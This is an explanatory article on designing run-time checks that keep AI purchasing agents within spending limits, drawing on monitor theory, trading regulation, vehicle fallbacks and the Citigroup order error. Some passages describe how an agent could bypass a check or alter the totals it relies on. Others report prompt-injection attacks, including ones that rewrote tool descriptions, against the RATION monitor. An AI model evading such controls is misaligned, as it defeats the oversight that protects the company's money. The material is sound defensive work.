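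*Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, also lists averages among the rules that such a monitor can't enforce. But a company can often rewrite an average as a total. A limit of $1,500 a day on average over a 30-day month is the same as a limit of $45,000 for the month, and the payment service can decline the first order that would take the total above that.

Another solution is a stricter rule that a program can check, such as forbidding the company to buy from any supplier on a list of those that have given gifts. Schneider notes that a stricter rule also enforces the original one but may rule out acceptable behaviour. A rule that forbade everything would prevent every breach, but it would also rule out all acceptable behaviour.

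A deadline, such as a rule that the agent must pay each invoice within 30 days, is a safety property because an unpaid invoice breaches it at a definite moment. But stopping the agent on day 30 doesn't pay the invoice, so stopping it can't enforce the rule. This is consistent with Schneider's theorem, under which a rule must be a safety property to be enforceable, though being one may not be enough.

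*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains the difference by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, since it can block the login. It can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units, because the passing of time breaks this rule, which the monitor can't prevent. The monitor would still detect the breach, so the company can monitor a deadline but not enforce it.

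*Edit Automata* describes monitors that can stop a program, but can also suppress one of its actions and let it continue, or insert an action of their own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed that such monitors can enforce more than safety properties, contrary to a common belief in the security community. Suppose every order must have a matching entry in the accounts. A monitor could hold back each order until the agent makes the entry, then release both. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), monitors that insert actions on a program's behalf can enforce further kinds of rules, including some that require an event to happen eventually.

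With these powers, a monitor could also pay an overdue invoice just before the deadline. But it would need access to the company's money and a way to tell a valid invoice from a false one, so it would lose the simplicity that made a separate check attractive. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that monitors of this kind can enforce only a smaller class of rules when their memory is limited to a finite number of states.

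### Choosing which rules to check at run time

Schneider's theorem excludes some rules, but many of the rest are also poor candidates for an automatic check. Koch proposes six criteria for sorting them. The table applies his criteria to the daily limit and to his requirement that supplier ranking be fair.

| Criterion | A run-time check suits a rule when | Daily limit | Fair supplier ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
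| Timing of harm | The harm must be prevented in advance | Yes, as the money leaves at once | Mostly no, as unfairness shows over many purchases |
| Observability | The facts are available before the action | Yes | Only in part |
| Determinacy | The rule is crisp | Yes | No |
| Judgement | Little social or ethical judgement is needed | Yes | No |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Partly, as some goods can go back | Mostly no, as the company can correct the next ranking |
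| Evidence | A log can show clearly what happened | Yes | Partly |

Koch adds that the intervention must be tolerable. Declining an order for toner is usually tolerable, but cutting the power to a flying drone isn't, however clear the rule. He describes the criteria as heuristics and hasn't tested them on real deployments. The criteria also provide no way to weigh a rule that meets four of the six.

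The company can enforce rules that don't suit a run-time check in other ways. It can restrict what the agent can do, for example by giving it a directory that contains only approved suppliers. It can send unclear cases with large consequences to a person, which is Koch's default. If the harm is slow enough to correct, it can also review decisions afterwards, for example by checking a sample of supplier rankings every quarter.

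A program may still be able to check part of a vague rule. The company could require three quotes for every order above $300, since a program can count quotes. An agent could comply by collecting three quotes and ignoring two of them, so the quarterly review would still be necessary. Koch warns that a translation can narrow a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic. For example, someone who saw only the rule about quotes might think it was all the company meant by fairness.

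### Errors in translation by language models

A company with hundreds of written rules may want a language model to turn them into code. So far, the generated rules are useful but not reliable enough to use without review. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, the rules caught 87 percent of risky programs in new cases and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot agent, the paper reports 95.56 percent precision and 70.96 percent recall, but it also describes the precision figure as the share of risky cases stopped, which is what recall normally means. The rules may therefore have missed either about 4 percent or about 29 percent of the hazards.

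The individual failures are more instructive than the rates, because a reader could easily overlook them:

- **Scope too narrow.** A law required cars to stay below 30 km/h in fog or rain. The generated rule applied this limit only in the fast lane.
- **Examples in place of a category.** A rule to protect sensitive files recognised only the files and folders named in the examples.
- **Scope too wide.** A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.
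- **Missing property.** A rule against heating unsuitable objects didn't recognise that a kettle filled with wine was unsafe on a stove.

Progent's model-written policies failed for a related reason. In ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules that people wrote with additional knowledge reduced the attack success rate from 3.9 percent to zero.

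A faulty rule is still easier to deal with than an agent that sometimes disregards an instruction. It gives the same wrong verdict every time, and the company can find the fault before the agent places any orders. A syntax check isn't enough for this, because a rule with the wrong scope is perfectly valid code. The person who set the limit can instead decide a list of difficult cases, without having to read the code:

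| Situation | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| $1,700 spent, new order for $300.00 | Approve |
| $1,700 spent, new order for $300.01 | Decline |
| $2,000 spent by 11:59 p.m., new order for $20 at 12:01 a.m. | Decline |
| $2,000 spent, $400 refund for last week's chair, new order for $100 | Decline |
| Nothing spent, new order for €450 at a rate of 1.12 | Decline |
| Total unavailable, new order for $20 | Decline |

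Since o1 tended to copy its examples, the company should keep some of these cases out of the instructions it gives the model.

Comparing two independent translations of the same limit can also reveal mistakes. Ferrando compared his timing monitor with a separately written program on every sequence of up to four events drawn from six kinds, and the two agreed on all 5,910 verdicts across 1,554 sequences. For rules about a single order, a solver like Progent's can search all possible amounts for any that one version allows and the other rejects. Neither method finds an error that both versions share. If both programmers had assumed that the day starts at midnight, their programs would agree on every order and still allow $4,000 in two minutes.

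## Choosing where and when the check runs

The company has a predicate for the daily limit and difficult cases to test it on, but it still has to decide which component runs the check and at what point in an order. The predicate can run in the agent's own program or at the payment service. An agent that pays on a shop's website might bypass a check in its own program but would still go through one at the payment service. A check that runs after the payment can only report a breach.

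### Six places for the check

An action passes through several layers between the model and the outside world, and a check can run at any of them. The table starts with the layer closest to the model.

| Place | Information available | What it can't stop | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Everything in the conversation, including the reason for an order | Any order, if the model disregards the limit | Whoever writes the instructions; text that the agent reads may also override them |
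| The agent's own program | The task and each tool call | Payments by another route, such as a script that the agent writes | The developers, and the agent itself if it can edit its files |
| A gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools | The tool and inputs of each call, from every agent that uses the gateway | Actions that don't go through the gateway | The team that runs the gateway |
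| The account or service provider | The amount, merchant, time and earlier charges | Spending from other accounts | The provider and the account's administrators |
| The operating system or network | Files, programs and network addresses | Misuse of a permitted connection, such as a $5,000 order from an approved shop | The system administrators |
| A physical interlock, such as a switch that cuts a robot's power when someone opens its cage | One or two physical conditions | Harm that doesn't involve those conditions | Anyone with access to the device |

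A check close to the model has more information about the purpose of an action. A program inside the agent can apply a separate limit to each project, whereas the payment service has no record of projects. A network filter usually can't read the amount of an order because it is encrypted.

Checks close to the model are also easier to bypass. If the company puts the daily limit in the function that the agent calls to place an order, an agent that can also control a web browser can type the card number into a shop's website without calling that function. The payment service would still check the charge, because every charge to the card needs its approval. Knight Capital had several checks on orders before they reached its router, but the router produced the faulty orders, so those checks came too early to catch them.

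The company should therefore enforce each limit at the last point that every relevant action must pass through and where the necessary facts are available. That point is the payment service for the daily limit and the gateway for a per-project limit. To keep the agent from bypassing the gateway, the company can block every other network connection from the agent's machine.

An additional check inside the agent's program can still save time by reporting that only $100 is left before the agent spends ten minutes comparing chairs it can't buy. If this check malfunctions, the payment service still declines the order.

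### The three tests of a reference monitor

Computer security has long had a standard for judging such a check. A reference monitor is the component that decides whether a user or program may perform an operation, such as reading a file. Security researchers usually trace the idea to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The version in the US government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires the monitor to be tamperproof, to check every operation and to be simple enough to analyse and test completely. This control isn't in the catalogue's baselines for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so organisations have to choose to adopt it.

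**Every action passes through the monitor.** To apply this test, the company has to list every way the agent can spend money. Besides the card, there may be payment details stored at a shop, a gift-card balance, or suppliers that invoice later. A check that covers only the card doesn't enforce a limit on the agent's total spending.

**The checked system can't alter the check.** This covers the check's program and the limit, recorded total and clock it uses. An agent with the password to the payment account could raise its own limit on the settings page. If the total comes from a spreadsheet that the agent fills in, the agent can get an order approved by leaving out an earlier one.

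**It is small enough to verify.** The daily limit consists of four short conditions, so engineers can check their behaviour at every boundary. A language model that reviews orders may catch many bad purchases, but engineers can't verify it this way because nobody can test all the text it might receive.

The payment service does well on the first two tests. However, its software contains much more than four conditions and a customer can't inspect it, so the company has to rely on the provider's engineering and on its own test orders. The company could write a small gateway that its engineers can verify, but then it would have to make sure every payment goes through that gateway.

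### Runtime assurance in vehicles and aircraft

The software that steers a driverless car or a drone is often too large to verify, and its designers can't fully predict how the parts that use machine learning will behave. Runtime assurance leaves this software unverified and adds a small, verified component to check its output. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno call such a component an enforcer in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. It passes on safe commands and replaces unsafe ones.

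The check runs in a fixed cycle, many times during a flight. For a drone that must stay within a field, one cycle works like this:

1. The sensors report the drone's position and direction.
2. The flight software calculates a command, for which it has a fixed amount of processor time.
3. The enforcer compares the command with the set of commands that are safe from the current position.
4. If the command is in the set, the enforcer passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it sends a command from the set.
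5. If the time runs out before there is a command to send, a second enforcer sends a default command, such as hovering.
6. The drone carries out the command until the next cycle.

If *s* is the drone's current state, α the proposed command and μ(*s*) the set of safe commands, steps 3 and 4 amount to

output = α if α ∈ μ(*s*), and otherwise any member of μ(*s*)

A command can keep the drone inside the field until the end of the cycle but leave it too close to the boundary for any later command to stop it in time. De Niza and colleagues therefore call a state enforceable only if some command leads from it to another enforceable state, and count a command as safe only if it leads to an enforceable state. A drone that starts in an enforceable state always has a safe command available in the next cycle, so it never has to leave the field. This holds only if the engineers have correctly modelled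 how the drone moves.

In the drone example, the enforcer intervenes when the drone is no farther from the boundary than the distance it covers in one cycle plus the distance its momentum can carry it during the correction. At 15 m/s, the drone covers 1.5 m per cycle with ten checks a second and 15 m with one. Checking more often therefore leaves more of the field available for normal flight.

The second enforcer is necessary because a late command can be as dangerous as a wrong one. The system reserves a small part of each cycle's processor time for this enforcer, so a fault in the flight software can't use up the time needed to send the default command. The delayed command may still arrive, based on old sensor readings, so the designers have to decide whether the drone should ignore it.

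De Niza and colleagues tried this on a small indoor drone, with a person using a game controller in place of an unpredictable AI. Their first enforcer used a general-purpose solver, and they never managed to guarantee how long it would take. When it took too long, a second enforcer made the drone hover and kept it inside the area. The test also needed six cameras to track the drone, which an operator wouldn't normally have over a field.

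The F-16 program and the self-driving monitor in *Certified Control* also check the output of a more complex pilot or planner. Simplex, an older design, switches to a simple, trusted controller when the system is about to become unstable, instead of replacing individual commands.

### The US rule on orders sent to the market

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, specifies where a check on trading must run and who must control it. Exchanges accept orders only from their members, but before the rule, brokers had begun to let customers send orders under the broker's identifier. Some of these orders went straight to the exchange with no check by the broker, an arrangement known as naked access. The broker was legally responsible for the orders but might not know about them, and some brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had suitable controls.

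The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that repeats itself, sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the fault went unnoticed for two minutes, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule has three main requirements for financial limits:

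- The broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading in advance.
- An automatic check rejects any order that would exceed a threshold before the order reaches the market.
- The broker has direct and exclusive control of the check.

The broker must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but instead enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit threshold alone wouldn't reveal the error.

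When checking a threshold, the broker has to count orders as soon as they are entered. One firm asked the SEC to let brokers count only executed trades, so that the block would begin after trades had exceeded the threshold. The SEC rejected this because exposure can grow very quickly. Knight Capital's position limits for some trading groups had this weakness because, as the SEC later found, they left out outstanding orders.

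Counting every order in full can overstate the risk, since some trading strategies place many orders and complete only a few. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders if a reasonable model predicts that most won't execute. If the model predicts that 5 percent will execute, a customer with $10 million of open orders uses only $500,000 of its threshold. The model then becomes part of the check, and an error could let the customer far exceed the threshold. Brokers that use such models have to monitor the models' accuracy.

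Some firms wanted to let a bad order through and cancel it immediately. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rejects this method because the order might execute before the cancellation arrives. It also rejects scrambling the order before sending it so that the exchange can't process it. In both cases the order has already left the broker, so the broker hasn't prevented its entry.

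Only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. It can't hand this power to an affiliated company or to the customer, which would then be "policing itself". The broker may use software from an outside supplier that is independent of the customer. It may also install the check on the customer's premises, but must then monitor it closely to make sure nobody else can change it.

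*Market Access Controls*, a set of findings by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports that some brokers wrongly let a trading venue set the thresholds for their bond orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists the same problem, along with brokers that didn't understand how an outside supplier's controls worked.

The purchasing company can divide control in the same way. The finance department, not the agent or the employee who wants the chair, should be able to change the $2,000 limit. The SEC's staff allow a broker to raise a threshold that has blocked orders if the broker considers the increase appropriate and records the reason.

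### Before, during and after an action

Only a check that runs before an action can prevent a breach entirely, but it needs all the facts in advance. That works for an order with a fixed price. It works less well for an action whose size depends on how long it lasts, such as renting a server at $3 an hour, because the total cost isn't known when the agent starts the server.

For such actions, the check has to run repeatedly while the action continues and be able to stop it, as the drone's enforcer does. The company could also set a maximum duration beforehand. If the server shuts down automatically after 24 hours, a check at the start can treat it as a $72 purchase.

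A check that runs after the action can find what earlier checks missed. The finance department might compare the payment service's total with the bank statement each night and find that a merchant has added a fee. It can then correct the total or ask for a refund, but it can't undo the payment if the merchant refuses.

Rule 15c3-5 combines checks before and after trading. Credit thresholds apply before an order reaches the market. Surveillance for fraud and manipulation can happen later, because it often requires looking at a pattern of trades. The broker's surveillance staff must still receive reports of executed trades immediately, which also gives them a more definite figure for the broker's exposure.

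A check that runs before a payment can still run too early if the charge changes afterward. Suppose an agent with a $500 limit submits a $480 chair for approval, and the shop then adds $45 for shipping. The approved order was within the limit, but the payment is $525. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. The payment service can close the gap by checking the final charge and making each approval valid only for the exact amount and merchant it checked.

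### Parallel orders and reservation

The total can also change between the check and the payment. Suppose the company runs 20 copies of the agent as parallel workers, and together they have spent $1,900 today. All 20 read that total at the same moment, and each is about to place a $50 order. Each check calculates $1,900 + $50 = $1,950 and approves the order. The 20 orders cost $1,000, so spending reaches $2,900. Each check applied the predicate correctly but didn't count the other 19 orders. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which operation finishes first.

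Reservation prevents overspending by having the payment service read the total, compare it with the limit and add the new amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first order raises the total to $1,950 and the second to $2,000. The third would raise it to $2,050, over the limit, so the service declines that order and the 17 after it.

The service must then settle each reservation. If the payment succeeds, the amount stays in the total. If it fails, the service releases the amount so another order can use it. A worker that crashes halfway leaves a reservation for money that nobody will spend, so many systems release old reservations automatically. But if the payment goes through after the release, the total no longer includes it. It is safer to check whether the payment went through before releasing the reservation. When the final cost is unknown, the service should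 reserve the maximum and release the unused part later.

Without reservation, the overshoot still has an upper bound. Let *L* be the limit, *S* the recorded total, *a*ₘₐₓ the largest permitted order and *n* the largest number of approved orders that can be missing from *S*. The check approves an order *a* only if *S* + *a* ≤ *L*. The missing orders add at most *n* × *a*ₘₐₓ to the true total, so

true total ≤ *L* + *n* × *a*ₘₐₓ

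The overshoot is therefore at most the number of actions in flight, *n*, times the largest action. With 20 workers, *n* is 19, because the check already counts the order it is approving. At $50 an order, the bound is $950, slightly above the $900 overshoot in the example. If each worker could spend the full $500 allowed per order, the overshoot could reach $9,500, bringing the day's spending to $11,500. The finance director's $500 margin, which allows for one missing order, would be far too small.

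FINRA describes a small overshoot of this kind at a broker whose system accepted one order above a customer's credit threshold before blocking further orders. When a total lags by a known time, *n* is the number of actions possible in that time. The SEC's $720 million example uses the same calculation, with 1,000 orders a second, a 120-second delay and $6,000 an order.

The company can also give each worker a fixed part of the budget, so that the workers don't have to share a total. The SEC allows brokers to do this across several exchanges. If a customer has a credit limit of $1,000,000 and trades on five exchanges, the broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each. The broker can't raise the limit at one exchange when the customer has used less at another, because each check has to treat the limits at the other four exchanges as fully used.

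Splitting a $2,000 daily budget equally among 20 workers gives each worker $100. The total can't exceed $2,000 even if the workers never communicate, provided each keeps its own count correctly. But a worker that needs a $150 chair can't buy it, even on a day when the other 19 have spent nothing. Reserving money from a shared budget before each order makes better use of the budget, but every order then depends on one shared service.

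### Spending alerts and spending limits from providers

Companies often rely on providers for these checks. The providers document controls that look similar on a settings page but limit spending very differently, as three of the controls mentioned earlier illustrate.

| Control | What happens when spending reaches the value | What the customer may still have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fastly's budget alert | The administrators receive a notice | Everything until someone intervenes |
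| Google Cloud's spend cap | The service pauses | Costs not yet in the estimate, and requests already under way |
| Stripe's card limit | Stripe declines further payments | Payments from up to the last 30 seconds, plus later tips and fees |

An alert does not cap spending. If the agent spends $80 an hour and triggers a $1,500 alert at 6 p.m., it will have spent $2,620 by the time the finance manager reads the message at 8 a.m. If the same alert arrived during office hours, the manager might stop the agent only a few dollars past $1,500.

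A cap that uses delayed cost figures still sets a maximum, but the customer has to know the delay to calculate it. If the figures are three hours old and the agent spends $40 an hour, spending will be about $120 over the cap when the cap takes effect. This is the overshoot bound again, and here the delay determines how much spending is missing from the total.

Enforcing the limit at the moment of payment gives the tightest bound of the three, because the provider can refuse each charge individually. Before relying on any such control, the company should check in the documentation whether the control stops the action or only reports it, how old the total can be, and whether the amount can change after approval. If the documentation doesn't give the age of the total, the company can't calculate the overshoot.

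### Cumulative limits for AI agents

Permission systems for AI agents mostly judge one action at a time, so they can miss the harm an agent does by repeating a permitted action. For example, someone might plant an instruction in a log file that leads an agent to restart a service over and over. Each restart may be permitted, but enough of them will keep the service unavailable.

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, describe a monitor that adds up what an agent does during a task. It comes from researchers at Purdue University and Perplexity, an AI company, and uses two kinds of limit:

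- **Limits from the user's request.** A language model reads the request before the task begins and extracts limits such as "at most $200 per transfer" or "at most 3 emails". A separate program then blocks any call that would exceed one of them.
- **Limits from past behaviour.** The system compares the task with earlier tasks of the same type. It blocks tools that such tasks don't normally use, and it sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something and the number of tokens. By default, each threshold is the value that 95 percent of the earlier runs stayed within.

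When a call would exceed a threshold based on past behaviour, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the threshold by half to avoid interrupting the agent again immediately. These thresholds are not firm limits, since after five interventions a threshold is about 7.6 times its original value (1.5⁵).

The researchers tested RATION against prompt injection on four collections of tasks. On DTap, the most difficult, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.7 to 16.5 percent, while the agent completed slightly more of its tasks under attack. On the other three, at most 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, which contains open-ended tasks, they switched on the controls one after another:

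| Controls in use | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| Limits on single calls, from the request | 22.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| Also limits on totals, from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% | 65.0% |
| Also a list of usual tools | 5.9% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| Also thresholds for accumulated activity | 1.4% | 57.3% | 63.3% |

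Limits on totals more than halved the number of attacks that got past the limits on single calls. The thresholds in the last row stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The decline in task completion without an attack may be due to chance, since the margin of error for that figure is about 12 percentage points.

Cumulative limits were less effective in the telecom part of DTap. Limits on totals reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.2 to 14.7 percent, and the thresholds for accumulated activity didn't reduce it at all. This may be because an attack that needs only one harmful call leaves little to add up.

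Du and colleagues also ran earlier defences on the same tasks. Progent, the rule language described in the previous section, allowed 2.2 percent of attacks on AgentDyn to succeed, but the agent completed only 6.7 percent of its ordinary tasks. Although RATION's own team chose the set-up, the comparison suggests that rules fixed at the level of single actions can be too strict for open-ended work, where an agent learns what it needs to do along the way.

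When the researchers optimised the attacks against RATION, the success rate on the telecom tasks rose from 6.4 percent to as much as 15.7 percent. Most of these attacks worked by changing the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION was designed to treat as trustworthy. After the researchers added a step that restores the original descriptions, at most 1.2 percent of the attacks succeeded.

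For the purchasing agent, the design leaves three gaps:

- A language model has to find the limits in the request. If it overlooks "at most $2,000", the program won't enforce it. The company should enter its fixed limits directly.
- The totals cover one task. An agent that kept within $500 on each of ten tasks could still spend $5,000 in a day, so the daily total has to continue from one task to the next.
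- The monitor updates its totals after a permitted call has run. If the agent could make several calls at once, they could pass together like the 20 orders of $50, unless the monitor reserved the amounts first.

### Several checks on one action

A company may need several checks on the same purchase. One might test whether the agent is allowed to buy from the supplier, another whether the budget is sufficient, and a third whether the price is up to date. If each check only approves or declines the purchase, the company can run them in any order and buy only if all of them approve.

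The company shouldn't add up scores instead. Suppose each of three checks gives one point for approval, and an order needs two points. An order that exceeds the budget could then pass because the supplier and price are fine. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, derives the general condition. If check *i* has weight *wᵢ* and an order needs a score of τ, an order that one check rejects can pass exactly when

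τ ≤ the largest sum of the weights with one check left out

With three equal weights of 1, that sum is 2. A required score of 2.5 would still let any single check block approval, but requiring all three approvals would be simpler.

The paper is mainly about checks that change an order instead of declining it. If the price check replaces an outdated price with the current one, the order's value changes, so an earlier result from the budget check no longer applies. Besanson proposes making the corrections first, recalculating everything that depends on them and then running all the checks again on the final order.

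He tested this in a simulation of an agent that reorders stock, using public retail data with artificial errors and no language model. In one simulated decision, an order appeared to be worth 31.06, below the cap of 35.54, but was worth 40.02 after the price was corrected. A system that ran each check once, on the original order, let it through.

In a run of 10,164 decisions, checking only once let through 239 orders that broke a limit after correction. When the system ran all the checks again, no order in any of 30 runs broke a limit. Individually correct checks can therefore approve an order that breaks their own limits. The count of 239 doesn't measure how common the problem is in practice, because Besanson deliberately set the cap between the values before and after correction.

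The sequence of corrections can also matter. Suppose the agent orders ten boxes of paper at an outdated price of $40 a box, the current price is $60, and $300 is left in the budget. If the budget check runs first, it cuts the order to seven boxes for $280, but the price correction then raises the cost to $420, which is over budget. If the price correction runs first, the order costs $600, and the budget check cuts it to five boxes for $300.

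Besanson applied his two types of correction in both sequences to 243 combinations of quantity, price and budget, and the results differed in 86 of them. He concludes that the sequence is part of the policy, so the company should specify it rather than leave it to the programmer. His method covers only a limited number of corrections. With three or more checks that change orders, one correction may make another necessary again, and he leaves open whether the process would always end.

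Checks that store earlier values can also pass on errors. In the simulation, the price check corrected orders using prices it had previously accepted. If it accepted a plausible but wrong price, it could later use that price to "correct" another order. This happened about 15 times per run in the main scenario. Requiring three consistent readings before relying on a price reduced the average to 0.2 per run.

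Besanson's guarantee also assumes that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action, and 20 parallel workers would violate that assumption. After every check has approved the final order, another worker may still spend the remaining budget before the payment goes through. The payment service therefore has to run the last budget check on the corrected amount and reserve that amount in a single step.

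## Deciding what the system does at the limit

So far, the payment service has declined every order over the limit. This works because the company keeps its money and can try to buy the chair again the next day, but a refusal can do more harm in other cases.

### Five possible responses

| Response | Example | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The payment service declines a $400 order | Doing nothing is safe | The agent tries another route or leaves a task half done |
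| Hold for approval | The finance manager decides about a $520 spare part | The action can wait, and a person can judge it | Nobody answers, or the person approves everything |
| Reduce speed or scope | A drone slows down near the boundary | A smaller action is still useful | The reduced action no longer serves its purpose |
| Hand over to a person | A car asks its driver to take the wheel | A capable person is present and has enough time | The person isn't ready |
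| Move to a safe state | A car brakes to a stop | The action is under way, and nobody can take over | The stopping place is dangerous |

Software can also reduce service at a limit instead of stopping. Zuplo's *Budgets and Costs* describes a gateway for AI models that can send a request to a fallback model once an application has used up its budget. If no fallback is set, the gateway rejects the request.

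To choose among the five, a designer can ask what happens if the action doesn't take place. If a purchase is blocked, usually nothing happens. But a car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second. If a check rejects a steering command without replacing it, the car continues on its old course, which is safe only until the next bend. A check on a moving vehicle must therefore substitute a safe command, as the drone's enforcer does in the previous section.

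Refusing a purchase can also do harm when it interrupts a series of actions. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, warn that stopping an agent partway through a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Suppose the purchasing agent has $600 left for the day and books a $450 flight. The payment service then declines the $300 hotel room, and the company has a flight it may not be able to use. The service could prevent this by checking the $750 total before the first payment.

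### Handing over control of a car

UN Regulation 157, the regulation on automated lane keeping, combines two of the responses. The car first tries to hand over to the driver and moves to a safe state if that fails:

1. The car issues a transition demand, which is a signal to take over. According to UNECE, it must also suspend whatever the driver was doing on the car's own displays.
2. The driver has ten seconds to respond.
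3. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

Under Regulation 157, an emergency manoeuvre is for a collision that the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s², and the driver can override the system at any time. The same deceleration appears in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed change to newer global rules.

When the car can locate the end of the permitted road in advance, these numbers determine the minimum distance before that point at which it must request a takeover if it is to stop in time. At 60 km/h, it travels 167 metres in ten seconds and another 35 metres while braking at 4 m/s², or about 200 metres in all. At 130 km/h, the two distances are 361 and 163 metres, or about 520 metres in all.

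Because a sudden downpour comes without such warning, the car may already be outside its ODD when it issues the transition demand. It still has to drive for ten seconds and then stop, so its designers need to make it able to drive briefly outside the ODD. Critics in Britain have questioned whether ten seconds is long enough for a driver to regain control safely.

Stopping in a lane is less dangerous in a traffic jam than on a fast motorway. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), the amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h also added provisions on lane changes and on the stopping manoeuvre. The amendment took effect in January 2023.

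UN Regulation 185, adopted in June 2026, covers fully automated driving. A vehicle without a driver can't hand over control at the edge of its ODD, so it needs a fallback that it can carry out by itself. The regulation's term for the intended result is "mitigated risk condition". According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules depend less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) and monitoring after the vehicles go into service. Much therefore depends on how well the manufacturer shows that its fallback works wherever the vehicle might need it.

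A vehicle can also reach the required condition without being safe. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition it needed to reach. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on this reporting rule from two months before adoption, notes that the rule doesn't require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe location, a term the regulation doesn't define, or when it gets into conflicts on the way to stopping. A driverless taxi's stop on a railway crossing could therefore count as a successful fallback under this rule.

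### Hard and soft blocks at Citigroup

The person who requests an action can override a soft block but not a hard block. In effect, a soft block holds the action for approval but lets the requester approve it. This arrangement failed on 2 May 2022 at Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London trading firm.

A trader at a firm later fined by two British regulators wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from one of those regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The quantity was in units of a share index, each worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

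The trader checked the value before going ahead, but the field the trader looked at depended on an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58 million, which the trader read as the expected 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

The software then opened a window with 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The window displayed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader was able to override all the soft blocks without scrolling down, and did so.

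The hard blocks worked, and the software forwarded only 284 orders. That is exactly 65 fewer than the number of stocks, which suggests that each hard block stopped one stock's order. But the hard limit on a single stock was $2 billion, more than 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader had intended. No hard block applied to the basket's total value, although the firm's New York desk had had such a block for about nine years.

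The Prudential Regulation Authority says orders worth $196 billion reached the firm's trading algorithm, while the Financial Conduct Authority puts the amount at $189 billion, with $255 billion blocked (FCA, 2024).

Further checks inside the algorithm suspended 242 of the 284 orders. Staff who were supposed to watch for problems received 284 alerts about oversized orders and didn't escalate them. The trader found the error while looking at another screen and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European indices had briefly fallen. A monitoring team sent an e-mail about the orders 20 minutes after the cancellation. The fines totalled about £61.6 million.

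One hard block on the total would have prevented all this. The London desk had a soft block at $100 million. A hard block at that limit, with a working calculation, would have let the intended $58 million through and stopped the actual order, which was 4,440 times the limit. Hard blocks suit errors of this size because nobody would place such an order on purpose. Soft blocks suit unusual but plausible actions, where the requester may have information that the check doesn't use and a mistake would be tolerable.

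The number of warnings also matters. A person who sees a single warning that an order is worth $444 billion has a good chance of noticing the mistake, but almost no chance if the same warning comes at the end of a list of 711.

### When the check itself isn't working

The warning about the London desk's $100 million soft block was at the bottom of that list. In place of the total, it had a message that the software couldn't find the value because market data was missing. The order could still go ahead, so the check failed open. A check that fails closed refuses an action when it can't tell whether the action is within the limit. The purchasing company's check fails closed, because it declines any order while the day's total is unavailable.

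Some products fail open unless the customer changes a setting. According to Zuplo's documentation, for example, its gateway lets requests through unmetered when the service that measures usage is down, even for an application that has already exceeded its budget. Customers who want the gateway to reject these requests have to set `throwOnFailure` to true. A budget also has no effect until someone enters a number and switches the budget on.

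The default of failing open is defensible. If the gateway failed closed, a fault in the metering service would stop every application that depends on it, including those well within their budgets. The cost of failing open is the rate of spending multiplied by the length of the outage. At $40 an hour, many companies would accept that cost to keep their service running. But a faulty agent that placed a $500 order every five seconds would spend $360,000 an hour, which is the kind of loss the limit is meant to prevent. An attacker could also remove the limit by crashing the metering service.

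Failing closed can also cause harm. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) lists delayed medical care, denied service and downtime among the possible harms of a strict policy. The right choice depends on whether wrongly blocking an action is worse than wrongly allowing it, and on how long an outage may last. For a moving car, the equivalent of failing closed is a controlled stop, because the car can't simply freeze.

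As a compromise, the company could give the agent an emergency allowance of up to $200 a day while the total is unavailable, and track that spending with a separate local counter. To keep the worst case at $2,500, the company would then have to lower the normal limit from $2,000 to $1,800.

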